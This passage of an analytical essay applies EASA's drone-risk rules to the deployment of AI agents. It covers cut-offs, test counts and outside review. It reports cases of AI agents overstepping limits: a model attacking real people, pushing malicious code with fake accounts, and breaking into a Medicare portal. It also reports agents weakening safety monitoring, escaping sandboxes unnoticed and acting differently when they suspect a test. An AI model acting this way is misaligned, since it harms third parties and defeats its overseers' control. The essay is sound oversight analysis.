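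Even a drone can travel far after it is switched off. In one of EASA's examples, a fixed-wing drone with a three-metre wingspan loses power at a height of about 150 metres. If it can still glide, it may travel 2,990 metres before it lands. If the termination system also sets the control surfaces to prevent gliding, a buffer of 151 metres is enough. A cut-off for an agent has to be equally thorough, because ending the agent's program does not cancel jobs it has already scheduled.

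Suppose an agent is converting 100,000 customer records to a new format when it crosses a boundary and triggers the cut-off. Stopping it would be safe if the whole job were a single database transaction, but agents often save large jobs in batches. With batches of 1,000, a cut-off after the fortieth batch would leave 40,000 records in the new format and 60,000 in the old one. Any program that could read only one format would then fail on at least 40,000 records.

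Letting the agent finish the job means trusting a model that has just gone outside its limits, so it is better to hand the job to a simple program. The deployer can write and test this program before the agent starts, so that it either completes the remaining batches or reverses the earlier ones. When the cut-off triggers, it removes all the agent's access at once, locks the database and runs the program. EASA accepts a similar arrangement for drones, in which a second, independent flight control system ends the flight in a controlled way inside the buffer.

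This may leave customers and staff unable to use the database for a few minutes. The program also takes effort to prepare, and for some jobs nobody will be able to write one. An agent should not do those jobs unwatched on a live system, because nobody could stop it safely.

### Edges that do not fit on a map

EASA asks operators to draw their zones on a digital map, with the flight geography in green, the contingency volume in yellow and the buffer in red. The operator can then compare the drone's position with these lines to within a few metres. An agent that works in a sandbox with no network connection can have an equally clear boundary, if the sandbox is set up correctly. A boundary is much harder to draw for an agent that needs the open internet.

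In the Medicare case, the public and non-public files were on the same portal. A deployer that listed permitted websites might well have included the portal, because an agent researching medical spending had good reason to read the published statistics. But a list of websites could not have shown which files on the portal were off limits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model could go online without crossing any technical boundary, so the only limit was the exercise's intended scope. AISI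 no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

That rate, about 21%, is a poor guide to ordinary office work, because AISI was testing hacking skills with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. But it shows that a limit is weak if it depends on the agent understanding what the deployer meant.

A deployer can often cut the agent's internet connection and give it saved copies of the websites it needs. The copies will go out of date, which matters more for train times than for last year's health spending. If the agent needs live pages, the deployer can make it use a separate program that fetches pages from any site but blocks logins and form submissions. This is less secure than cutting the connection, because a request for a page can carry private information to the website's owner.

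It helps to divide the work between two agents. One browses the web but has no passwords or private data. The other has no internet connection and uses the first agent's notes to work on the company's files. If the browsing agent goes wrong, it has little to leak and fewer ways to do damage.

Some tasks don't allow this separation. An agent that books medical appointments has to use personal details, visit live websites and submit forms in the same session. The deployer can narrow its credentials and limit the sites it can book on, but these limits don't prevent a wrong booking on a permitted site. Having a person approve each booking before the agent submits it may be worth the delay.

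## Evidence: how safe operation earns wider permission, and who checks it

Before a deployer stops approving each medical booking, it needs evidence that the agent will book correctly. An aviation authority needs the same kind of evidence before it lets a drone fly unwatched, and SORA has fairly exact rules about what counts as evidence.

### The weaker grade decides

Robustness, the grade that EASA gives most safety measures in SORA, is the lower of two others: integrity, or how well the measure works, and assurance, or how good the evidence for it is. These are the possible combinations:

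| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium integrity | Low | Medium | Medium |
| High integrity | Low | Medium | High |

Five of the nine combinations are rated low and only one is rated high. An operator with too little evidence gains nothing from buying a better parachute and should pay for tests instead.

The table gives a medium grade both to an excellent parachute with moderate evidence that it works and to a moderately good parachute with strong evidence. An authority might reasonably prefer the second, since it can be more certain how well that parachute works. But a single grade is easy to apply, and it stops applicants from making up for missing evidence with better engineering.

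### Declaring, supplying evidence and being verified

The level of assurance depends mostly on who has to be convinced that a measure is good enough. At the low level, the applicant declares that it is, and the authority may ask for the evidence later. At the medium level, the applicant also submits the evidence, unless it followed a method that EASA has published. At the high level, the authority checks the claim or appoints someone else to check it.

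The requirements for training a crew to judge the weather depend on the level of assurance. For low assurance, the operator declares that it has trained its staff and keeps the evidence available. For medium assurance, it needs a syllabus and must teach both theory and practice. For high assurance, the authority approves the syllabus and verifies that the crew are competent.

Declarations take little effort for everyone involved, so they suit low-risk flights. Their value depends on how often the authority asks to see the supporting evidence.

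The evidence required for the drone's design increases in the same way, but the requirements are stricter. At SAIL I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone complies. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, which crewed aircraft also need. National authorities still assess everything outside the design, such as the operator's procedures and staff.

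This division makes sense because many operators buy their drones and couldn't explain how the flight software works. A company that deploys an AI agent is usually in the same position. It can show how it set up the sandbox and passwords, but only the developer can supply evidence about how it trained the model.

### Thirty, three hundred and three thousand hours

A designer can argue from the drone's construction that it will seldom fail, or fly it for a long time to see how often it fails. EASA calls the second approach functional-test-based and asks for at least 30 hours without a failure for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III.

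These numbers come from the rule of three in statistics. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) allows one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III. A drone with exactly that failure rate has a 0.999 chance of getting through any one hour without losing control, so its chance of getting through 3,000 hours is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.05. It would therefore fail the test 95 times out of 100, which is what 95% confidence means here.

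For a rate p and a test of n hours, the general form is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Good drones can also fail the test. One that loses control once in 3,000 hours is three times better than SAIL III requires, but it has only a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to lose control about once in 28,000 hours. Designers who choose this test need to be confident that their drone loses control far less often than the limit allows.

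If there is one loss of control, the rule of three no longer applies. The same reasoning then gives 4.7 in place of 3, so the designer needs about 4,740 hours in total to support the same claim. With two losses of control, the designer needs about 6,300 hours.

EASA requires the designer to record each failure and find out why it happened, rather than simply fly on until the results look good. If the designer then changes the drone, it may need extra tests to show that the hours already flown still count, and the drone must pass them before the programme can resume. In extreme cases, the designer has to start the programme again.

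Without such a rule, a designer could repeat the test until the drone passed by chance. A drone exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. So a record of clean hours is convincing only if the authority also knows about any failed attempts.

### Why the hours run out at SAIL IV

EASA considers the method unfeasible for SAIL IV and above. The rule of three would require 30,000 flight hours for SAIL IV, 300,000 for SAIL V and 3 million for SAIL VI. One drone flying day and night would need about three and a half years to meet the SAIL IV requirement and 342 years to meet the one for SAIL VI.

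The cut-off is partly a judgement about cost. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* lists 30,000 hours for SAIL IV and rules out the method only above SAIL V. Twenty drones flying eight hours a day would reach that total in about six months, which a large company could probably afford.

The CAA raises a more basic objection, warning that flying hours do not allow an accurate analysis of some systems, such as software, and that designers should analyse these directly. Motors wear out more or less at random, so more hours give more chances to catch a failure. A programming error appears every time certain inputs occur, but only then, and a thousand more hours in fine weather may never supply those inputs.

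Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing software this way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the failure rates that airliners require, around one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such a rate.

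Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if you know almost nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program was built.

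A drone with 3,000 clean hours has met the test for SAIL III. A company with a hundred of these drones, each flying ten hours a day, will fly another 3,000 hours in three days. If the test is all anyone knows, there is an even chance that the fleet will have a loss of control in that time. This is consistent with the SAIL III limit, which would allow about three. The permission is meant to ensure that losses of control are rare enough given who is underneath.

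### From 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre

An operator can also earn wider permission through its ordinary flights, a process EASA calls reliability growth. In EASA's example, which fits the one-metre drone from the earlier sections, the operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per km². After 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control, the authority may let it fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per km².

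To do this, the operator needs a safety record about ten times better than the drone's present permission requires. SAIL II allows one loss of control per 100 hours, so a drone at that limit would average thirty in 3,000 hours.

EASA attaches several conditions, which are mostly about whether the old hours say anything about the new flights:

- The flights must represent the operator's real work, including the limits of what the drone may do.
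- Crews must have followed the same procedures, training and maintenance instructions throughout.
- Any changes to the drone must leave the argument intact.
- The more populated area must not bring new hazards, unless the operator has dealt with them by testing or analysis.

A suburb might well bring new hazards, such as cranes or radio interference that affects the link to the pilot. The airspace is another obstacle, since flights over a suburb normally need SAIL IV unless the operator can justify a lower air class. EASA accepts reliability growth only where the new flights need no additional mitigation for problems like these, so 3,000 clean hours may not be enough to allow the drone to fly over the suburb.

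How the operator builds up its flight hours also matters. If a hundred drones fly thirty hours each, they log 3,000 hours in total, but none flies long enough to show that a motor wears out after 200. EASA therefore wants designers to set life limits for such parts based on the drone that has flown the most. It also lets operators pool their hours, provided their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

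Ordinary flying hardly tests some equipment. For example, 3,000 flight hours in which nobody needed the parachute don't show whether it would open. For such equipment, the CAA recommends induced-failure tests, in which the tester deliberately causes a failure and checks what happens.

### What American flights have and haven't shown

The FAA has gathered evidence on flights beyond visual line of sight through its BEYOND programme, which began in October 2020 with eight state, local and tribal governments and their partners. A regulator can learn a good deal from such a programme about what goes wrong. But under EASA's rules, nobody could combine its flight hours to get a particular drone approved, because the partners flew different aircraft under different procedures.

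Delivery companies report the largest flight totals. Zipline, an American company that also flies in Africa, announced its millionth delivery in April 2024, after flying more than 70 million miles. At 60 to 70 miles per hour, that is around a million flight hours. If none of those flights killed anybody, Zipline could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its death rate was below about three per million hours, three times SORA's target. It would need about 200 million miles without a death to show that it met the target.

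Counting losses of control helps because they happen much more often than deaths. An operator can measure how often it loses control within thousands of flight hours, then use the ground risk model to estimate how often those losses would kill someone. That estimate is only as accurate as the model.

### A software update at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes how one drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

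The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a wrong altitude indication "from a recent software update", according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had caused the drones to register that they had already landed.

Accounts differ on why the readings were faulty. Bloomberg saw NTSB documents and reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the update made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The disagreement doesn't affect the point here, because both accounts involve the update.

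Amazon had also removed a safeguard. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* explains that earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. The switches might have given the software a second way to check whether the drone had landed. An older model's good record would have been weak evidence about the safety of a drone without them.

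DroneXL (2025) reported that the FAA approved Amazon's revised software on 12 March 2025. A spokesperson said Amazon had used several sensor inputs to deal with the lidar problem, but would not explain the fix in detail. An outsider can't judge from this whether the fix was good.

Under EASA's test-hours method, the designer has to freeze the drone's configuration before it starts counting flight hours, and a later change may invalidate hours already flown. EASA also warns that changes made after approval may take more work to justify than if the designer had used another method. A designer that has only flown the drone knows that the old version worked but not why, so it may be unable to show which parts a change affects, as a designer that has analysed its software often can.

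Amazon's next accident at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, came from a test of how an MK30 would land in an emergency just after a delivery, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that caused substantial damage. The result was embarrassing but useful, because a delivery company could fly for years before a cart and another drone were in the way at the same time.

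### How many clean tasks an agent needs

The rule of three works just as well for AI agents, with tasks in place of flight hours. The last column below assumes that a deployer relies on its ordinary work of 500 tasks a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months |
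| 1 in a million | 3 million | 16 years |

Agents have one large advantage over drones in testing: a deployer can run many copies at once on a copy of its systems. A thousand copies, each repeating a ten-minute task, would finish about 3 million tasks in three weeks. The time needed for testing, which was impractically long in Butler and Finelli's airliner example, is therefore less of an obstacle for agents, at least for moderately rare failures.

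A crashed drone is hard to miss, but somebody has to check an agent's work to know whether a task went wrong. If the checks catch only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks rule out a failure rate of one in 500, not one in 1,000. The deployer would need 6,000 apparently clean tasks to rule out one in 1,000.

It also has to count only the tasks in which the agent could have failed. After missing one of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. A rate of four in 481 million would be misleadingly low, because the scan found no sign of internet access in more than 470 million of the transcripts, and an agent without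 internet access can't break into a website.

Reliability growth could work for an agent that issues refunds. Suppose its deployer starts it on 200 customer accounts and will tolerate one serious mistake in 100 tasks. The deployer then wants to expand to 2,000 accounts, where a mistake could do ten times as much damage, so it wants the rate below one in 1,000. It can expand the agent's access after 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake, if the other 1,800 accounts are much like the first 200. But if some belong to businesses that pay by invoice, the agent has no record with those. The deployer also should not let the agent start changing customers' addresses at the same time, because its refund record is not evidence that it can do that safely.

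### What a new model does to the record

AI developers replace their models every few months, which is like swapping a drone's whole autopilot. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the rate of unauthorised use fell at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A deployer who relied on a careful record of the older model would have greatly overestimated the newer one's rate. The rate could also rise with the next model, and the deployer would then underestimate it.

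EASA lets a drone's designer keep counting flight hours logged before a design change if it can show that the change does not affect their validity. How much extra testing the designer must do depends partly on the nature of the change. An engineer can argue that a new propeller does not affect the radio link, but it is much harder to make that kind of argument about an AI model, because training can alter its behaviour almost anywhere. Since nobody can inspect a new model and list what stayed the same, it is safest to assume that it starts with no record of safe operation.

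A deployer that needs 30,000 clean tasks and handles 500 a day takes 60 days to prove one model, and will have just finished when the developer offers the next. The old model's record doesn't carry over to the new one. The deployer might keep using the old model for longer, if the developer allows that. Otherwise it could save its test tasks and run the new model through all of them on a copy of its systems before the switch, perhaps in a single night.

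Smaller changes also count, such as giving the agent a new tool or rewording its instructions. Before December 2024, a change to how a drone reads its height might have seemed minor too. A deployer can at least keep the agent's tools and instructions fixed during a test, as EASA requires for drones, and list any later changes.

### Whether the tests resemble the work

A drone has a flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, heights and weather in which it may fly. The designer can test the extremes of that range and be fairly sure how the drone will behave between them. Nobody can define a similar range for the requests that customers might send to an agent.

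Suppose a deployer tests its refund agent on 30,000 simple requests and finds no mistakes. This result supports a failure rate below one in 10,000 for simple requests, but the tests left out disputed payments, which make up one in twenty real requests. If the agent gets one in fifty of those wrong, its overall failure rate in real use is at least 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000.

Taking test tasks at random from real requests would fix most of this, since disputes would turn up about as often as they do in practice. It works less well for rare and dangerous requests. If fraudsters send one request in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none, so the deployer has to write those tests and report their results separately. Unlike drones, AI agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

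Pooling records between companies raises similar difficulties, because two firms that use the same model may give it quite different tools and data. But if they bought the same invoice-processing product and set it up the same way, there is no obvious reason they shouldn't share a record. Small firms would benefit most from this.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

So far, the most serious outside checks on AI developers' safety claims have been ones the developers agreed to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that there is little risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The report makes its case through a chain of claims, a little like the portfolio that a drone operator submits under SORA. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment that Anthropic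 has not noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

One supporting argument is that Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Like any argument from a predecessor's record, it is weaker if the successor behaves differently, and Anthropic lists among its own limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

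METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

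In SORA's terms, METR was satisfied with the flight because the drone was small. That is a good reason to allow a flight, but it isn't evidence that the operator can keep control, and it will stop applying as drones get bigger. The safeguards would get a low grade for assurance, and therefore for robustness, even if they work well.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. On EASA's scale for drones, this is close to medium assurance, where the applicant gives its evidence to someone else to read, though EASA would be unlikely to let a designer veto the result.

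Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a different arrangement five days earlier, in which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its findings. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate and need to understand how tests of AI models go wrong.

In November METR published two documents about a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. Both were based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed again that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

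An outside check ought to produce this sort of disagreement, but readers can do little to settle it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its broad conclusions and describe what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it more unfortunate that nobody else can examine it.

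Outside checks can help before the checker reads anything. Anthropic was preparing material for METR when it discovered the transcripts that its first incident search had missed.

METR could publish its doubts but had no power to stop Anthropic from using a model. That power would require a law. It is also unclear whether anyone is ready to audit these claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

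She seems right about the largest risks. EASA can verify a drone because it has defined loss of control and decided how many hours without one are enough. Nobody has done the equivalent for a catastrophe caused by AI. But outsiders can check smaller claims. If a deployer says that its agent stays out of the payroll system at least 999 times in 1,000, an outsider can set up 3,000 realistic tasks and count how often the agent enters it.

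## When failure is deliberate or shared rather than random

Counting how often an agent enters the payroll system in 3,000 test tasks is informative only if the agent behaves the same way at work. This is not a concern with a drone's motor. SORA's numbers are based on the assumption that failures are accidents, which is reasonable for drones but may be wrong for AI agents.

### Failures as accidents

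SORA's use of an average population density for the adjacent area depends on EASA's assumption that the direction and duration of a fly-away are random.

The usual causes of a fly-away fit this assumption fairly well. The Finnish transport regulator, Traficom, lists causes including satellite navigation failure, a flight control stuck on its last input, pilot error, wind and a lost data link. A drone with a stuck control flies towards whatever is ahead of it. Wind is less random, since it can blow towards the same town all day, but its direction doesn't depend on how many people live there.

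SORA's containment figures also come from multiplying probabilities. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a paper from a drone trade association, sets out JARUS's reasoning for low containment. The drone has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving its operational volume, and the system for ending the flight has a one in ten chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance of a long uncontrolled flight.

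This multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent. Suppose half of all departures happen because a computer freezes, and that computer is also supposed to end the flight. The termination system then fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the others, or 55% overall. The chance of a long uncontrolled flight rises to 5.5 in 10,000. An independent termination system, which EASA suggests for medium and high containment, avoids this problem.

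The test-hours method makes a similar assumption. EASA's 95% confidence depends on a binomial or Poisson distribution, which assumes that every hour has the same chance of failure, regardless of what happened in the others. The calculation also assumes that the test flights are typical of later ones.

### Leaving for a reason

An AI agent that goes beyond its limits often does so to finish its task. "Deliberate" here means only that going beyond them serves a goal the agent is pursuing. It doesn't require malice or consciousness.

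AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage. Unlike a drone with a stuck control, which might have gone anywhere, the model targeted the systems that ran its test.

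In the most serious case from AISI's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 also chose its target, the person who could let its code in. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

The average can greatly understate the danger from this kind of departure. In the earlier drone example, the adjacent area had about 540 people per km² on average, but the town within it had 5,000. A drone that always headed for the town would expose about nine times as many people as the average implies.

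The gap can be larger for an agent. Suppose an agent that escapes its sandbox can reach 100 systems, and only one of them holds private data, the records of 20,000 employees. If the agent picked one system at random, it would expose 200 records on average. If its task gave it a reason to look for the employee records, it would expose all 20,000. Even if it went to that system in only one escape out of ten, the average would be 2,000, ten times the average for a random pick.

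The deployer rarely knows how likely an agent is to reach each target, so it should grade the agent by the worst one it could reach. EASA already grades a drone flight by the most densely populated part of its planned footprint. For agents, the same rule should also cover targets outside the planned footprint.

Taken literally, this would rule out any agent with an internet connection, since it can reach almost everything. A deployer can narrow the list to systems that the agent has or could find credentials for, and to those that might help with its task. Guessing what might help is difficult, though. Few people would have predicted that research into medical spending would end in a break-in at a Medicare portal. Passwords and administrator accounts are useful for almost any task, so it is safest to assume that an agent may look for them.

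### When the safeguards stop being independent

An agent with a reason to cross a boundary may also have a reason to avoid whatever would stop it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. If the same agent can both cross a boundary and disable the alarm, multiplying the two failure rates underestimates the chance that both failures happen together.

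AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes one of AISI's experiments, in which researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

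The model declined to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six overall. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off and had told it to escape. The result therefore measures the model's ability to escape unnoticed, and an agent doing office work may never try. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

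A monitor that catches 90% of an agent's accidental errors may catch a much smaller share of its deliberate attempts to evade detection. A deployer can test for this by instructing a model to evade the monitor on a copy of the system and recording the catch rates for errors and evasion separately.

### Awareness of being tested

In 96% of AISI's runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This makes it hard to infer from a clean test record how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

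Suppose a deployer's agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious mistake, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in a test, and it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 tasks show how it behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. By the rule of three, those 120 tasks can rule out a failure rate of one in 40, whereas all 3,000 would have ruled out one in 1,000.

AISI's figure does not establish that pessimistic reading. The model may have considered that it was being tested without believing it, or believed it without changing what it did. The suspicion was also correct, since AISI was testing the model. It matters a great deal how often the same thought occurs during ordinary work, which the figure doesn't measure. If the model wonders about being tested in nearly all of its real tasks too, the tests resemble the work in this respect, and the record is more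 useful than it looks.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. cheema explains that an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, and 43% of transcripts reached it. This figure cannot be compared directly with AISI's 96% because the tests and measures were different, and it is unclear whether the awareness made the choices better or worse.

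There is some direct evidence that observation changes what agents do. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. This leaves the monitor with less to read, though it does not necessarily mean the agents behave worse.

The uncertainty also makes improvement hard to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about why newer models do better. A deployer will see the improvement in ordinary work if it comes from better training, but may not if the models are better at recognising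 tests.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that makes this mistake in real use could harm real people while treating the task as an exercise.

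The mistake also doesn't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since an agent that behaves badly while suspecting a test has still shown that it is capable of doing so. Suspicion does weaken the evidence from good behaviour, because the agent may be behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested.

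Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced emissions only then. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn during training to behave differently when tested without anybody intending it.

The remedy is also similar. A deployer can collect evidence from ordinary work by having staff check a random sample of finished tasks, which the agent had no special reason to regard as tests. This is slower than testing thousands of copies of the agent overnight, and it exposes real customers to any mistakes. The deployer therefore has to start with tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

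### One model in many places

SORA's arithmetic can also break down when a single cause makes several things fail together, even if nobody intended it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. EASA recommends looking for such causes when several drones fly relative to one another, as in a light show, and adapting SORA to them in consultation with the authority. If 300 drones depend on the same satellite signal, jamming it could send them all off course at once.

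AI deployments are more like a drone light show than a set of separate drone companies, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance of failing seriously on any day. If the failures are independent, about one agent will fail per day on average, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If a single cause makes all the agents fail together, most days will have no failures, but about once every three years all 1,000 will fail on the same day.

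Both cases average one failure a day, so a limit on each agent's failure rate wouldn't distinguish between them, even though the consequences would be very different. A bank can investigate one wrong payment, but it may be unable to help a thousand customers whose agents all sent money to the wrong place on the same morning. A safeguard such as holding unusual payments for a day may also fail if the bank has too few staff to review them.

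A large test record is also less informative when failures share a cause. Suppose a model misreads a new tax form that comes into use in January. A deployer could run 300,000 tasks without a failure in December and not discover the problem. Every company that uses the model would then encounter the form in the same week.

The incidents of 2026 clustered in this way. All four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests happened in misconfigured tests built by the same partner. In AISI's July tests, eWeek counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. If those 43 are among the 122, the other models together misbehaved in one run out of 79. The rate would then be about 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the rest, so the overall rate of 8% would be a poor estimate for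 either.

A deployer might try to reduce shared failures by using a second developer's model as a monitor or a backup. That should help with faults peculiar to one model, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar, though less prominent, behaviour to Mythos 5's in models from other developers. The same web page may also mislead both models. A spending cap or a file lock doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't interpret anything.

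### Grounding a fleet

Aviation authorities respond to shared failures by grounding every aircraft of the affected type. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the same flight-control software acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

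A developer that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw it much faster, since it can cut off every customer within minutes. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. A sudden cut-off could also do harm by interrupting thousands of agents mid-task. Businesses that rely on one model therefore need to plan for losing it, whether it fails or is withdrawn.

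Somebody also has to notice that the failures are connected, because each company may see only one odd mistake and blame its own instructions. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, the proposed Part 108 would require drone operators to report to the FAA every loss of control, unauthorised access, and any damage above $500, though the final rule may not keep these duties. An authority that received similar reports about AI agents could recognise a failure that had already happened at other companies, even if it was new to the company that reported it.

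Spreading out upgrades would limit the damage further. If a tenth of companies adopt a new model in its first week, a fault that shows up within days will affect only their agents. Companies have little reason to go first, though, unless the developer offers them something for it.

### Separate rules for hostile acts

Aviation can answer the complaint that SORA ignores deliberate harm by pointing to other rules that deal with it. In the United States, the proposed Part 108 would require operators to keep unauthorised people out of their drones, networks and buildings, and to have policies for responding to cyberattacks. Manufacturers would have to design protection against intentional electronic interference.

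The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles airport screening, would also vet people in key positions. According to *Securing the Skies* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell, this would cover operations supervisors, flight coordinators, and anyone with unescorted access to the drone or its cargo. The TSA would check them against criminal, immigration and intelligence databases, for a fee of about $244 per person. It would also have to approve delivery companies' security programmes, which might include screening parcels for dangerous items.

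This division of labour works well for drones. An engineer can calculate how often motors fail without estimating how many criminals want to hijack a drone, and security staff can deal with the threat of hijacking.

Many of the security measures that Part 108 would require of drone operators also apply to attacks on AI agents. An outsider may steal an agent's credentials or hide instructions in a web page for the agent to follow (prompt injection). Deployers can likewise control who has access to the agent, limit what it reads, and report breaches.

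Vetting carries over less well when the agent itself is the source of the danger. A background check is informative because a person stays the same person from year to year and usually wants to avoid prison. A model has no criminal record to check, and its developer may replace it within months. The nearest equivalent is its record in tests and at work, which brings back the problem of awareness.

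Separate rules for accidents and attacks could also leave a gap. When an agent breaks into a website to finish a routine task, its deployer may regard this as a malfunction and the website's owner may regard it as an attack. If one authority handled accidents and another attacks, each might reasonably leave the case to the other. A rule for AI agents would need to cover unauthorised access whatever the reason for it.

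### Designing for the worst case

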